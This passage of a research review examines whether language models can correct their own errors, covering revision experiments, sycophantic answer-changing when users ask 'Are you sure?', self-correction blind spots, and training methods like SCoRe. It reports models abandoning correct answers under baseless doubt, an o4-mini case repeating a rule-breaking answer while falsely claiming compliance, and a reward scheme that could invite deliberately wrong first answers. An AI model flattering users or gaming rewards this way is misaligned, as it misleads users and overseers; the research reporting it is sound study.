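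Separate runs would not agree well either. If every question had the same two rates, the first answer would soon stop affecting later ones, and the final answer to each question would then have a 65% chance of being right whenever the loop ended. Two long runs would both be right or both be wrong on only about 54% of questions. The earlier formula for outcome consistency gives (2 × 0.65 − 1)² = 0.09, close to the bottom of its scale.

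Constant rates are probably a poor assumption over many rounds. Some questions are easy enough that the model would never abandon the right answer, and others are so hard that it would never find it. Most of the switching would then happen on the questions in between, and there would be less of it than constant rates predict. Constant rates also can't produce one sequence in Huang and colleagues' results. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round and 90.0% after two, which would require a recovery rate of about 140%. However, the rise in the second round was only four answers out of 200, so chance could explain it.

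### Results across 29 models

Zhang's study tested 29 models with published weights on GSM8K, BoolQ and Corr2Cause, in which the model judges whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, or just under half of the cases overall. The BoolQ result is roughly what one would expect, because most models' first answers there were between 80% and 90% correct, which left more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

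Individual results vary widely. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get about half of those questions right, so poor judgement alone does not explain the drop. The answer format may have contributed, or the review prompt may have made the model reverse itself.

Zhang openly reports weaknesses in the records. The models did not all run with the same prompts, temperature or length limits, and Zhang could check the original paired outputs for only two of the 82 combinations of model and test. In one, OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K answers right both before and after revision. This apparent stability may partly reflect the setup, since the prompt told the model to keep its answer unless it could point to a definite contradiction, and the software often kept the old answer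 when the model made no explicit choice. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 27 correct answers and lost 31, but about half of its first attempts had hit the length limit before the model finished reasoning.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K also conflict. Its score rises from 35.5% to 36.1% in the main results but falls from 35.5% to 8.3% in a separate set of diagnostic runs. Zhang could not establish how the two sets of runs relate and warns against using one to support the other.

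The low starting scores on GSM8K are a further reason for caution. Llama-3.1-8B began at 17.4% and Llama-3.1-70B at 35.5%, whereas the older Llama-2 scored 62.0% on Huang and colleagues' sample in 2023. Newer models in the same family are unlikely to be so much worse at school maths. Tight length limits or trouble extracting the final number may have caused many first answers to be marked wrong, and a second attempt could then succeed by putting a number where the scoring software checked for it. If so, some of the smaller model's high recovery rate comes from fixing the format of answers, not the reasoning. The formula and the worked example are still arithmetically correct, but the 25.6-point gain is weak evidence that models can find flaws in their own mathematics.

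One way to limit the harm from revision is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to predict whether a revision was worth requesting, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence and whether the format was correct. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% when it kept every first answer, 72.3% when it revised every one, and 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer raised it by 27.6 points.

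Zhang treats the results for gates as exploratory because the records don't always show that the questions used to build a gate were separate from those used to test it. A gate is also fitted to questions with known answers, so its rule for when to trust a revision comes partly from an answer key that the model doesn't have when it revises.

### When the prompt expresses doubt

A request to reconsider can contain a hint about what the answer should be. Zhang tested this on BoolQ by giving 11 models five different review instructions while holding their first answers fixed. Two instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one was neutral. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch led models to correct more wrong answers, but also to change even more correct answers to wrong ones.

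*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how models respond when a user only questions their answer. In its FlipFlop experiment, a model did a classification task, such as judging whether an argument was valid, and a simulated user then replied with a phrase like "Are you sure?" In 67,640 such conversations, ten models of that time changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

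The phrasing mattered more than the authority behind it. These are the averages for the five challenges:

| The user's challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks if the model is absolutely certain | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| Asks if the model is sure | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| Claims a doctorate in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| Reports that a teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
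| Simply disagrees and asks if the model is sure | 57.3% | −22.9 |

The user made these challenges whether or not the model was right, so they carried no information about whether its answer was correct. None contained an argument or a fact about the question. In some, the user did claim that the answer was wrong, and a sensible person might give that some weight, especially if it came from a teacher. Researchers call a model's tendency to defer to the user in such cases sycophancy.

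Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes weren't entirely random. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. It still lost accuracy, for the same reason that Llama-3.1-70B did. If every question had offered two options, each change would have turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Repeated reconsideration at GPT-4's rates would then have brought its accuracy to about 74% (30.3 ÷ 40.7), below the 88% of its first answers.

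Two customers who ask a shop's agent the same question could therefore get different answers because one of them sounded doubtful. In such a case, reconsidering makes the agent less consistent, even when its first answers agree. The ten models are now old, and newer ones may be less likely to change their answers when challenged. Laban and colleagues also found that training a small model on artificial conversations of this kind cut the loss of accuracy by 60%.

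### Tasks with answers that a model can check

The most favourable recent results come from a June 2026 paper by Stav and colleagues that compared different kinds of task. Their strongest case was Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem consists of a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can take a very long search, but checking a proposed one takes only a single pass through the list.

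Five models each attempted 234 SAT problems and then reviewed their answers with no outside help. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for a Gemini Pro model. On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors. It changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

The model might have made some of this improvement without a second pass. In the review prompt, Stav and colleagues told the model to check each condition one by one, while in the first prompt they told it only to satisfy them all. They checked that their review prompts revealed no new facts about the task, but by the standard that Huang and colleagues applied to Self-Refine, the first prompt should also have included the instruction to check each condition. Still, the second pass plausibly helped in its own right, since a model can't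 check a complete set of values until it has written one.

On other tasks the gains were smaller and came with far more disruption. Stav and colleagues tested five models on 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% after revising its answers. It corrected 15% of all answers and changed 8.5% from right to wrong, so almost a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong for a net gain of 6.5 points. Since only 13.5% had been right at first, it abandoned nearly two thirds of its right answers. Four of the five models abandoned more than half of theirs, though many of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

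The study also compared the 23 kinds of reasoning task in the benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two other language models rated each kind for how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it required. Tasks with higher ratings tended to have larger average gains from revision, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. Film recommendation, for example, scored low on both ratings and lost 4.3 points. The pattern is loose, though. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a set of clues, gained the most, at 16.2 points, despite a below-average score for ease of checking. The task with the highest score for ease of checking, closing sets of nested brackets, gained only 3.1 points.

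Some tasks have no right answer to check, such as the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues when it reviewed them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved. Frequent revision is therefore not always harmful, but an agent that changes nearly everything it reviews isn't using the review to decide what needs changing.

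Stav and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0 and compared each revised answer only with the model's first answer. They didn't test whether a majority vote using the same number of calls would have done as well. A vote might do badly on SAT, since one problem can have many valid solutions and the samples might never agree on one. But voting is the obvious alternative for multiple-choice questions, so without that comparison the practical value of the smaller gains there is unclear.

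### An open-ended test

Most of these experiments use questions with one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) wanted a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules, so they asked models to write trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to produce four questions with a tempting wrong answer like this, without copying any from the existing tests. In half of the sessions they invented the questions, and in the other half they looked for suitable existing riddles.

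Three language models judged each question, and it failed if any of them found that it broke a rule. The model that wrote the questions then described what was wrong with each failed one and tried again. On average, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

This procedure has the same flaw as an oracle label, because the judges told the model which questions had failed and valid ones stayed in the final count. A better comparison is with a model that simply tries again. If each failed question had the same chance of being valid on the second attempt as on the first, the share of valid questions would rise from 17% to about 31% for invented questions and from 29% to about 49% for riddles. After reflection, the shares were 28% and 60%. Reflection apparently helped with invented questions only by providing another attempt. It helped more with riddles, perhaps because rejecting a riddle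 narrows the search, as rejecting an option does in a multiple-choice question.

Weatherhead and colleagues also compared reflection directly with a plain retry, in which the models replaced their failed questions without written reflection. The plain retry did about as well as retrying with keywords or with step-by-step advice that the model had written for itself. Retrying with a written explanation of the failure did somewhat better on average, but for six of the eight models individually, the difference could have been due to chance.

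When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that random failures would have matched about 75% of the time, so only the difference of about ten percentage points is evidence of repetition. In one case, o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, chose a famous riddle about lily pads spreading over a lake. Its written reasoning included the rule against using questions from the existing tests, but also the false claim that this riddle wasn't one of them. After the judges rejected the riddle, the model chose it again.

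Extra training in reasoning didn't help models gain more from reflection in this test. Weatherhead and colleagues report a gain of 0.036 for reasoning models and 0.111 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores for each model don't support that difference, since the average gain was about 0.216 for both the five reasoning models and the three others. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and each took part in only eight sessions, so the finding may not extend to newer models.

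### Conditions for successful revision

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no major study in which models improved their best first answers on general tasks using only their own feedback. They did identify circumstances in which revision worked:

- The answer comes in parts that the model can check separately. If it lists politicians born in New York, it can ask itself where each one was born.
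- The answer is easy to verify. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and simple arithmetic shows whether a solution works.
- Reliable external feedback is available, such as the error message from running a program.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or make revisions, often with more than 100,000 examples.

Later work supports the point about easy verification, with the SAT results as the clearest demonstration so far, but it also weakens the survey's negative conclusion. Stav and colleagues tested five models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which covers a wide range of problems, many of them not exceptionally easy to check. On the open-answer part, all five improved by a statistically significant amount, with DeepSeek V3.1 going from 35.3% to 47.0%. On the multiple-choice part, only two clearly improved and two got slightly worse. Even with these mixed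 results, the claim that prompted models can't improve their own reasoning outside a few special tasks now seems too strong.

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, so large collections of written feedback are also less necessary. External feedback still has an advantage, and agents that learn from failed attempts, such as those built with the Reflexion method, often depend on it.

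Kamoi and colleagues also asked whether revision beats other ways of using the same amount of computation, and found that too few studies had compared them. Two years later, neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues compare revision with a majority vote, so Huang and colleagues' older result on debate is still the most direct evidence.

The survey traced most failures to the feedback stage. Models could usually fix an answer when given reliable feedback on what was wrong with it, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves. That would explain why an answer key helped so much in the early experiments, since the key identified wrong answers and the model no longer had to work out whether to change them.

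## Whether a model can find its own mistakes

Kamoi and colleagues' survey found that models struggle mainly with giving themselves useful feedback. To correct an answer, a model has to detect that it is wrong, locate the wrong step, and then repair that step. Comparing scores before and after revision can't show where a model failed, so researchers test each skill separately. They ask a model whether an answer is right, ask it to identify the first wrong step, or mark the wrong step and ask for a replacement.

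Noticing a mistake, locating it and correcting it are different tasks, and a model can succeed at one but fail at another. An answer of minus three apples, for example, shows that something went wrong but not where. A model that solves the problem again may correct its answer without noticing the mistake.

### Locating a wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and closing nested brackets. Software did most of the marking of the first wrong step in the bracket puzzles. At least three people without specialist knowledge marked each of the other chains, and they almost always agreed.

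Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right, compared with 24.7% for PaLM 2 and 14.8% for GPT-3.5. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

When a model judged every step separately, it found more of the mistakes but also reported more mistakes in flawless chains. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgement is another chance to raise a false alarm. For instance, if a model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, a flawless 12-step chain will pass only about 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

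To test whether PaLM 2 could repair a mistake once it knew the location, they told it which step in its own chain was the first wrong one. The software kept the earlier steps, had the model rewrite the wrong step until the text changed, in at most eight tries, and then let the model finish the chain. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a random step. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became right.

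| Puzzle | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Nested brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Giving the model the true location of the mistake helped on every puzzle, which supports the view that difficulty finding mistakes held the models back. But the paper's title overstates how well they could correct mistakes, since more than half of the wrong answers to every puzzle stayed wrong. The procedure also gave the model a kind of oracle label, because it revealed that the chain contained a mistake, and it stopped the model from repeating the same step.

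Only PaLM 2 was checking its own output in the locating test. The other models' scores measure how well they found a different model's mistakes.

### Detection without repair, and repair without detection

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three models attempt 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li asked each model whether its wrong answers were correct, asked it to check and correct them, and then asked it to correct them with a hint taken from its own attempt to locate the mistake.

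| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Number of wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Wrong answers detected | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Corrected without a hint | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Corrected with its own hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% of its mistakes but corrected nearly 30%, so it probably fixed many of them just by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 detected about 80% of its mistakes but corrected a slightly smaller share than Haiku did. GPT-3.5's detection score may be misleading, though, because Li asked only about wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

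GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse with the hints, perhaps because many hints pointed to the wrong step. According to the paper's abstract, the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight of its 30 mistakes with hints and five without. Together with the PaLM 2 results, this suggests that telling a model where its mistake is helps when the location is right, and that models often can't find the location themselves.

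DeepSeek was the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its mistakes without a hint. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes the error-depth hypothesis to explain it. Under this hypothesis, weaker models make many shallow mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, which they can fix by rechecking their work. Stronger models avoid most of those, and their remaining mistakes are deeper, such as misunderstanding the problem. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

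The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek corrected five mistakes out of 30, so its true rate could be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, and a model that has misunderstood a problem may not be able to tell. Claude doesn't fit the pattern well, because only 37% of its errors were calculation mistakes, yet it corrected slightly more than GPT-3.5 did. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) nevertheless repeats the paradox as a general finding about weaker and stronger models. A strong model can correct its mistakes well where checking is easy, as Gemini Pro did on Stav and colleagues' SAT problems.

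### The same error in two places

None of this shows whether models have special trouble with mistakes because the mistakes are their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested that by putting an identical error in two different places:

- In the internal condition, the software writes the error into the model's own answer, as if the model had produced it, and the model continues from there.
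- In the external condition, the error is in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply.

In one item, the question is 1 + 1 and the supplied answer is 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the 3 was in its own answer.

The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 GSM8K problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had inserted, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had actually made. Tsui counts how often a model still reaches the right answer and calculates

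blind-spot rate = 1 − (accuracy after internal errors ÷ accuracy after external errors)

A model that recovers from 80% of external errors and 20% of internal ones has a blind-spot rate of 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 75%. A rate of zero means the model recovers from both kinds of error equally often.

Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average rate of 64.5%, but they varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own answers, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had an average rate of 41.4%. Oddly, it did worst on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the errors in users' messages but only 42.7% of those in its own answers.

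Adding the single word "Wait" after an internal error reduced the average blind-spot rate by 89.3%. These are the fourteen models' average accuracies, in per cent:

| Condition | Trivial questions | GSM8K problems | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal error | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Internal error, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| External error | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

### Is the ability there but not triggered?

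Tsui concludes that the models had the ability to correct these errors but didn't use it. The effect of "Wait" is good evidence of this for planted errors, because the word gives no information about how to solve the problem. A model that goes on to solve it must already have been able to.

Some of the blind spot may come from the lack of a second attempt rather than from a failure to recognise the error. In the external condition, the model has to write a new reply, so it can get the right answer by solving the problem from scratch without examining the user's attempt. In the internal condition, the model is partway through an answer that already looks finished on the trivial questions, so it is likely to stop there. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it comes in the conversation.

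"Wait" also hints that something is wrong, which is true of every case in this benchmark. An agent at work doesn't know which of its steps are mistaken. If the software added "Wait" after a correct step, the agent might abandon it, as models often abandoned right answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" The benchmark can't measure that harm, so the 89.3% reduction doesn't show that adding "Wait" would make an agent more accurate overall.

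Planted errors are also probably easier to correct than natural ones, because they are often mistakes the model wouldn't have made itself. Tsui tested this by putting three small models' own mistakes in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and question set.

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, corrected 89.5% of the planted GSM8K errors when they came from a user, but only 6.4% of its own mistakes on another set of maths problems. Those problems were harder, which explains some of the difference. But when Tsui left out the two hardest groups, the correction rate rose only to 12.5%.

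Tsui treats these percentages as a minimum because they count only the mistakes that a model demonstrably knew enough to catch. Larger models might catch more. But the small models failed to correct most of their natural mistakes even when those mistakes were moved to a user's message, so the 64.5% isn't an estimate of how many everyday errors a model could fix if prompted to look for them.

### Explanations for the blind spot

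Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Developers mostly train chat models on polished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in collections of training examples. The median example contained none of these words in five ordinary collections, and 30 and 170 of them in two large collections of text from reasoning models.

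To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Almost none of them were about maths, yet the model's blind-spot rate fell by 76.0% on a benchmark that is mostly maths. Part of that fall came from lower accuracy after external errors, which also reduces the rate. On the GSM8K problems, accuracy after internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy after external errors dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%. The rate on those problems fell from 97% to 35%, and it would still have fallen to 44% if external accuracy had stayed the same, so most of the improvement is real.

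Tsui also looked inside two small models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and these numbers differed in a regular way between internal and external errors. When Tsui shifted the numbers for internal errors towards the external pattern, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The model's handling of errors therefore depends partly on whether they appear as its own text or the user's, although the shift closed less than half of the gap. "Wait" hardly moved the numbers in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

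Petrova and Vejsiu (July 2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues to write. This depends on the spectral radius, ρ, which is roughly the factor by which an operation multiplies a disturbance each time it repeats. After ten repetitions, a disturbance shrinks to about 35% of its original size if ρ is 0.9 and grows to about 259% if ρ is 1.1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

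They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if the size of its effect on the internal state, κ, is above a threshold:

κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

For ρ = 0.95, the threshold is about 0.026, and they estimate the effect of "Wait" at 0.243. But their theory predicts no blind spot at ρ = 0.95, so "Wait" would have nothing to fix. When ρ is 1 or more, where the theory does predict a blind spot, they call the threshold vacuous. Their proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

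The theory also doesn't match the experiment it is meant to explain. It treats an external error as fixed text and an internal error as one that arises while the model writes, whereas Tsui's software inserted both as fixed text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their measurements agree with the theory, but given these problems, the agreement is weak evidence for it. The training-data explanation has much better support.

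### When author and critic share a misconception

Training a model, or inserting a word at the right point, may get it to check its work, but the check still relies on the model's own understanding. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but its agent counts the days from dispatch and refuses a valid refund. When the agent reviews the decision, it counts from dispatch again and approves the refusal.

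*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures generator–evaluator self-consistency, which is whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes and when it judges. The model produces something with a particular property, then judges in a separate call whether it has that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, a Gemini 2.5 model listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, then judged that the line did not have all of them.

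They ran 12 tests of this kind on ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and covered 491 concepts. The tests need no answer key, because they compare the model only with itself. Since a model can agree with itself by luck, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the results:

score = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a yes-or-no test, 80% agreement gives a score of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The models averaged 0.89 when they had to produce a valid example of a concept and then recognise it, but 0.60 when they had to list several examples.

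Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a collection of doctor-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in clinical cases. Models that agreed more with themselves repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. A score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

Shared misconceptions could explain this. If a model leaves a necessary safety warning out of its advice and then judges the advice acceptable without it, its two answers are consistent but both wrong. The link weakened considerably when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test that resembles this case, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and may then endorse it. The confirmed mistakes included triage advice that was broadly sensible but omitted warnings or the signs that a patient needs urgent care.

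A tendency to say yes might also explain this result, because a model that approves most of what it reads will often agree with itself regardless of what it understands. The study doesn't fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

The link also appears only when comparing models with each other (p = 0.036), and the study had just ten models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not clearly more prone to mistakes (p = 0.66), as one might expect them to be if shared misconceptions were the main cause. The study is a good reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a sign of safety, but it is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes.

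The problem for self-critique doesn't depend on that result. Suppose an agent makes 60 random slips and 40 mistakes caused by misconceptions. Each review catches 80% of the remaining slips but only 5% of the remaining mistakes caused by misconceptions.

| | Slips left | Misconceptions left | Misconceptions as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After one review | 12 | 38 | 76% |
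| After two reviews | 2.4 | 36.1 | 94% |

An agent that reviews its own work removes most of the mistakes that vary from run to run, which makes it more accurate and more consistent. Most of the mistakes that recur are left, and they make up most of the remaining errors. Because the agent approves them every time, further reviews achieve very little.

Tsui suggests passing a model's output to another agent, which would turn an internal error into an external one. That might prompt a check, but an agent running on the same model would have the same misconceptions. The small models did poorly with their own mistakes even when these came from a user, which suggests that this approach would often not be enough.

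A critic built on a different model helps only where its misconceptions differ from those of the first model. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite research in which leading models often made the same mistakes. In the refund case, a program that calculated the deadline from the delivery date would catch the error, because it wouldn't depend on any model's reading of the rule.

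## What reasoning models gain from training and from rechecking

Most of the experiments so far prompted a model to review its work without training it to do so. Developers can also train a model to correct itself, and reasoning models now recheck their work unprompted. Training may make a model more accurate because it corrects more of its mistakes or because it makes fewer to begin with. Studies that separate these two effects mostly find that the model makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

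### Why copying corrections didn't teach correction

The obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce examples of corrected mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems from the MATH dataset. The model answered each problem, was told there might be an error, and answered again. The instruction was the same whether or not the first answer was right.

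The researchers made the training examples in two ways. For STaR, they had the model attempt each problem twice and kept the transcripts in which a wrong answer became right. For Pair-SFT, they made artificial corrections by pairing a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table gives percentages of all problems.

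| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong became right | Right became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Real corrections (STaR) | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Real corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Artificial corrections (Pair-SFT) | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Artificial corrections and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

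After training on real corrections alone, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than before, perhaps because every training example began with a wrong answer. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged prevented most of this damage, but the model then corrected fewer mistakes too. In the last row, it neither corrected nor spoiled any answers. The model had mostly learned how often to change its answer, and little about when an answer was wrong. Kumar and colleagues call the slide into making few or no changes "behaviour collapse".

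A second problem is distribution shift. The training examples contain mistakes that the model made before training, but the trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, on code, Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

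### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids distribution shift because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes. But it doesn't prevent behaviour collapse, because if the reward depends on the final answer, a model can get full reward by answering well the first time and then repeating that answer. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow.

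Their own method, SCoRe, has two stages:

- In the first stage, the model earns rewards for right second answers and pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the untrained model. It therefore has to learn to improve on a first answer that it can't change much.
- In the second stage, the model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for improving between them.

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The bonus is

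bonus = α × (second score − first score)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. These are the totals for α = 2:

| First answer, second answer | Scores | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right | 0 + 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right, right | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | 1 + 0 | −2 | −1 |

The model now receives less total reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for never finding the right answer. It could therefore get the most reward by learning to give a wrong first answer and then correcting it. There is little sign that this happened. First-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell only from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

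On MATH, a model trained with SCoRe got 64.4% of its second answers right, 4.4 points more than its first answers. Across the 500 test problems, it corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 correct answers to wrong ones. Before that training, the model had corrected 23 and made 79 wrong. One problem asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The trained model first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1, which was wrong. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, to get 24 and correctly answered 3, without identifying its earlier error.

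Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4, so the 15.6 points measure a change in the effect of review, not a rise in accuracy. Most of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from spoiling fewer right answers, and only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong ones. The harm rate fell from 30% to about 2%, while the recovery rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

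The training improved self-correction more on code. After it, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, even though the model saw no test results. It changed 15.2% of all its answers from wrong to right, up from 7.9% before training, and 3.0% from right to wrong, down from 4.9%.

Part of the improvement on MATH would have come from any training on the problems. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single attempt, 61.8% of its first answers were correct, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answers. They also compared revision with majority voting, which most studies of prompted revision do not. Voting over 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while producing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. For a model trained to revise, then, revising an answer helped more than generating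 another one. They trained SCoRe for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

Other researchers have since trained models to correct themselves within the chain of thought. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that lets the model flag a step as wrong and then replace it. The model learns to write better steps before it learns to correct them, because poor judgment and poor revision could make each other worse.

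All of these methods need a way to tell right from wrong during training, which is harder in medicine than in maths or code. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, had a model branch into many lines of reasoning about an exam question and compared each final answer with the key. They scored each step by the lines that passed through it:

step score = (right lines − wrong lines) ÷ all lines

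A step that led to six right answers and two wrong ones would score 0.5. Training then taught models to prefer reflections that led to a right answer over ones that led to another mistake. Seven small models gained 2.25 points on average across seven sets of medical questions. However, the training also included ordinary examples of good and bad reasoning, and the test scores cover only final answers, so some of that gain may have come from better first attempts.

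### Did reinforcement learning create the habit of checking?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that often questions its own steps. DeepSeek had also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a program checks the model's final answer, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running its code. R1-Zero was rewarded for right answers and for using the required format, but not for checking its work. Its chains of thought still grew longer, and it began to stop, reconsider and go back. DeepSeek highlighted one such passage as an "aha moment".

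Training could teach a model to check its work without anyone intending it. If reasoning chains that include a check reach the right answer slightly more often, rewarding right answers makes everything in those chains more likely, including the check. This only works if the model already writes a check occasionally.

In a 2025 pilot study, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues argued that base models already write reflective passages before any reinforcement learning. They also found that much of this reflection was superficial. In their view, reinforcement learning made reflection more common and more useful.

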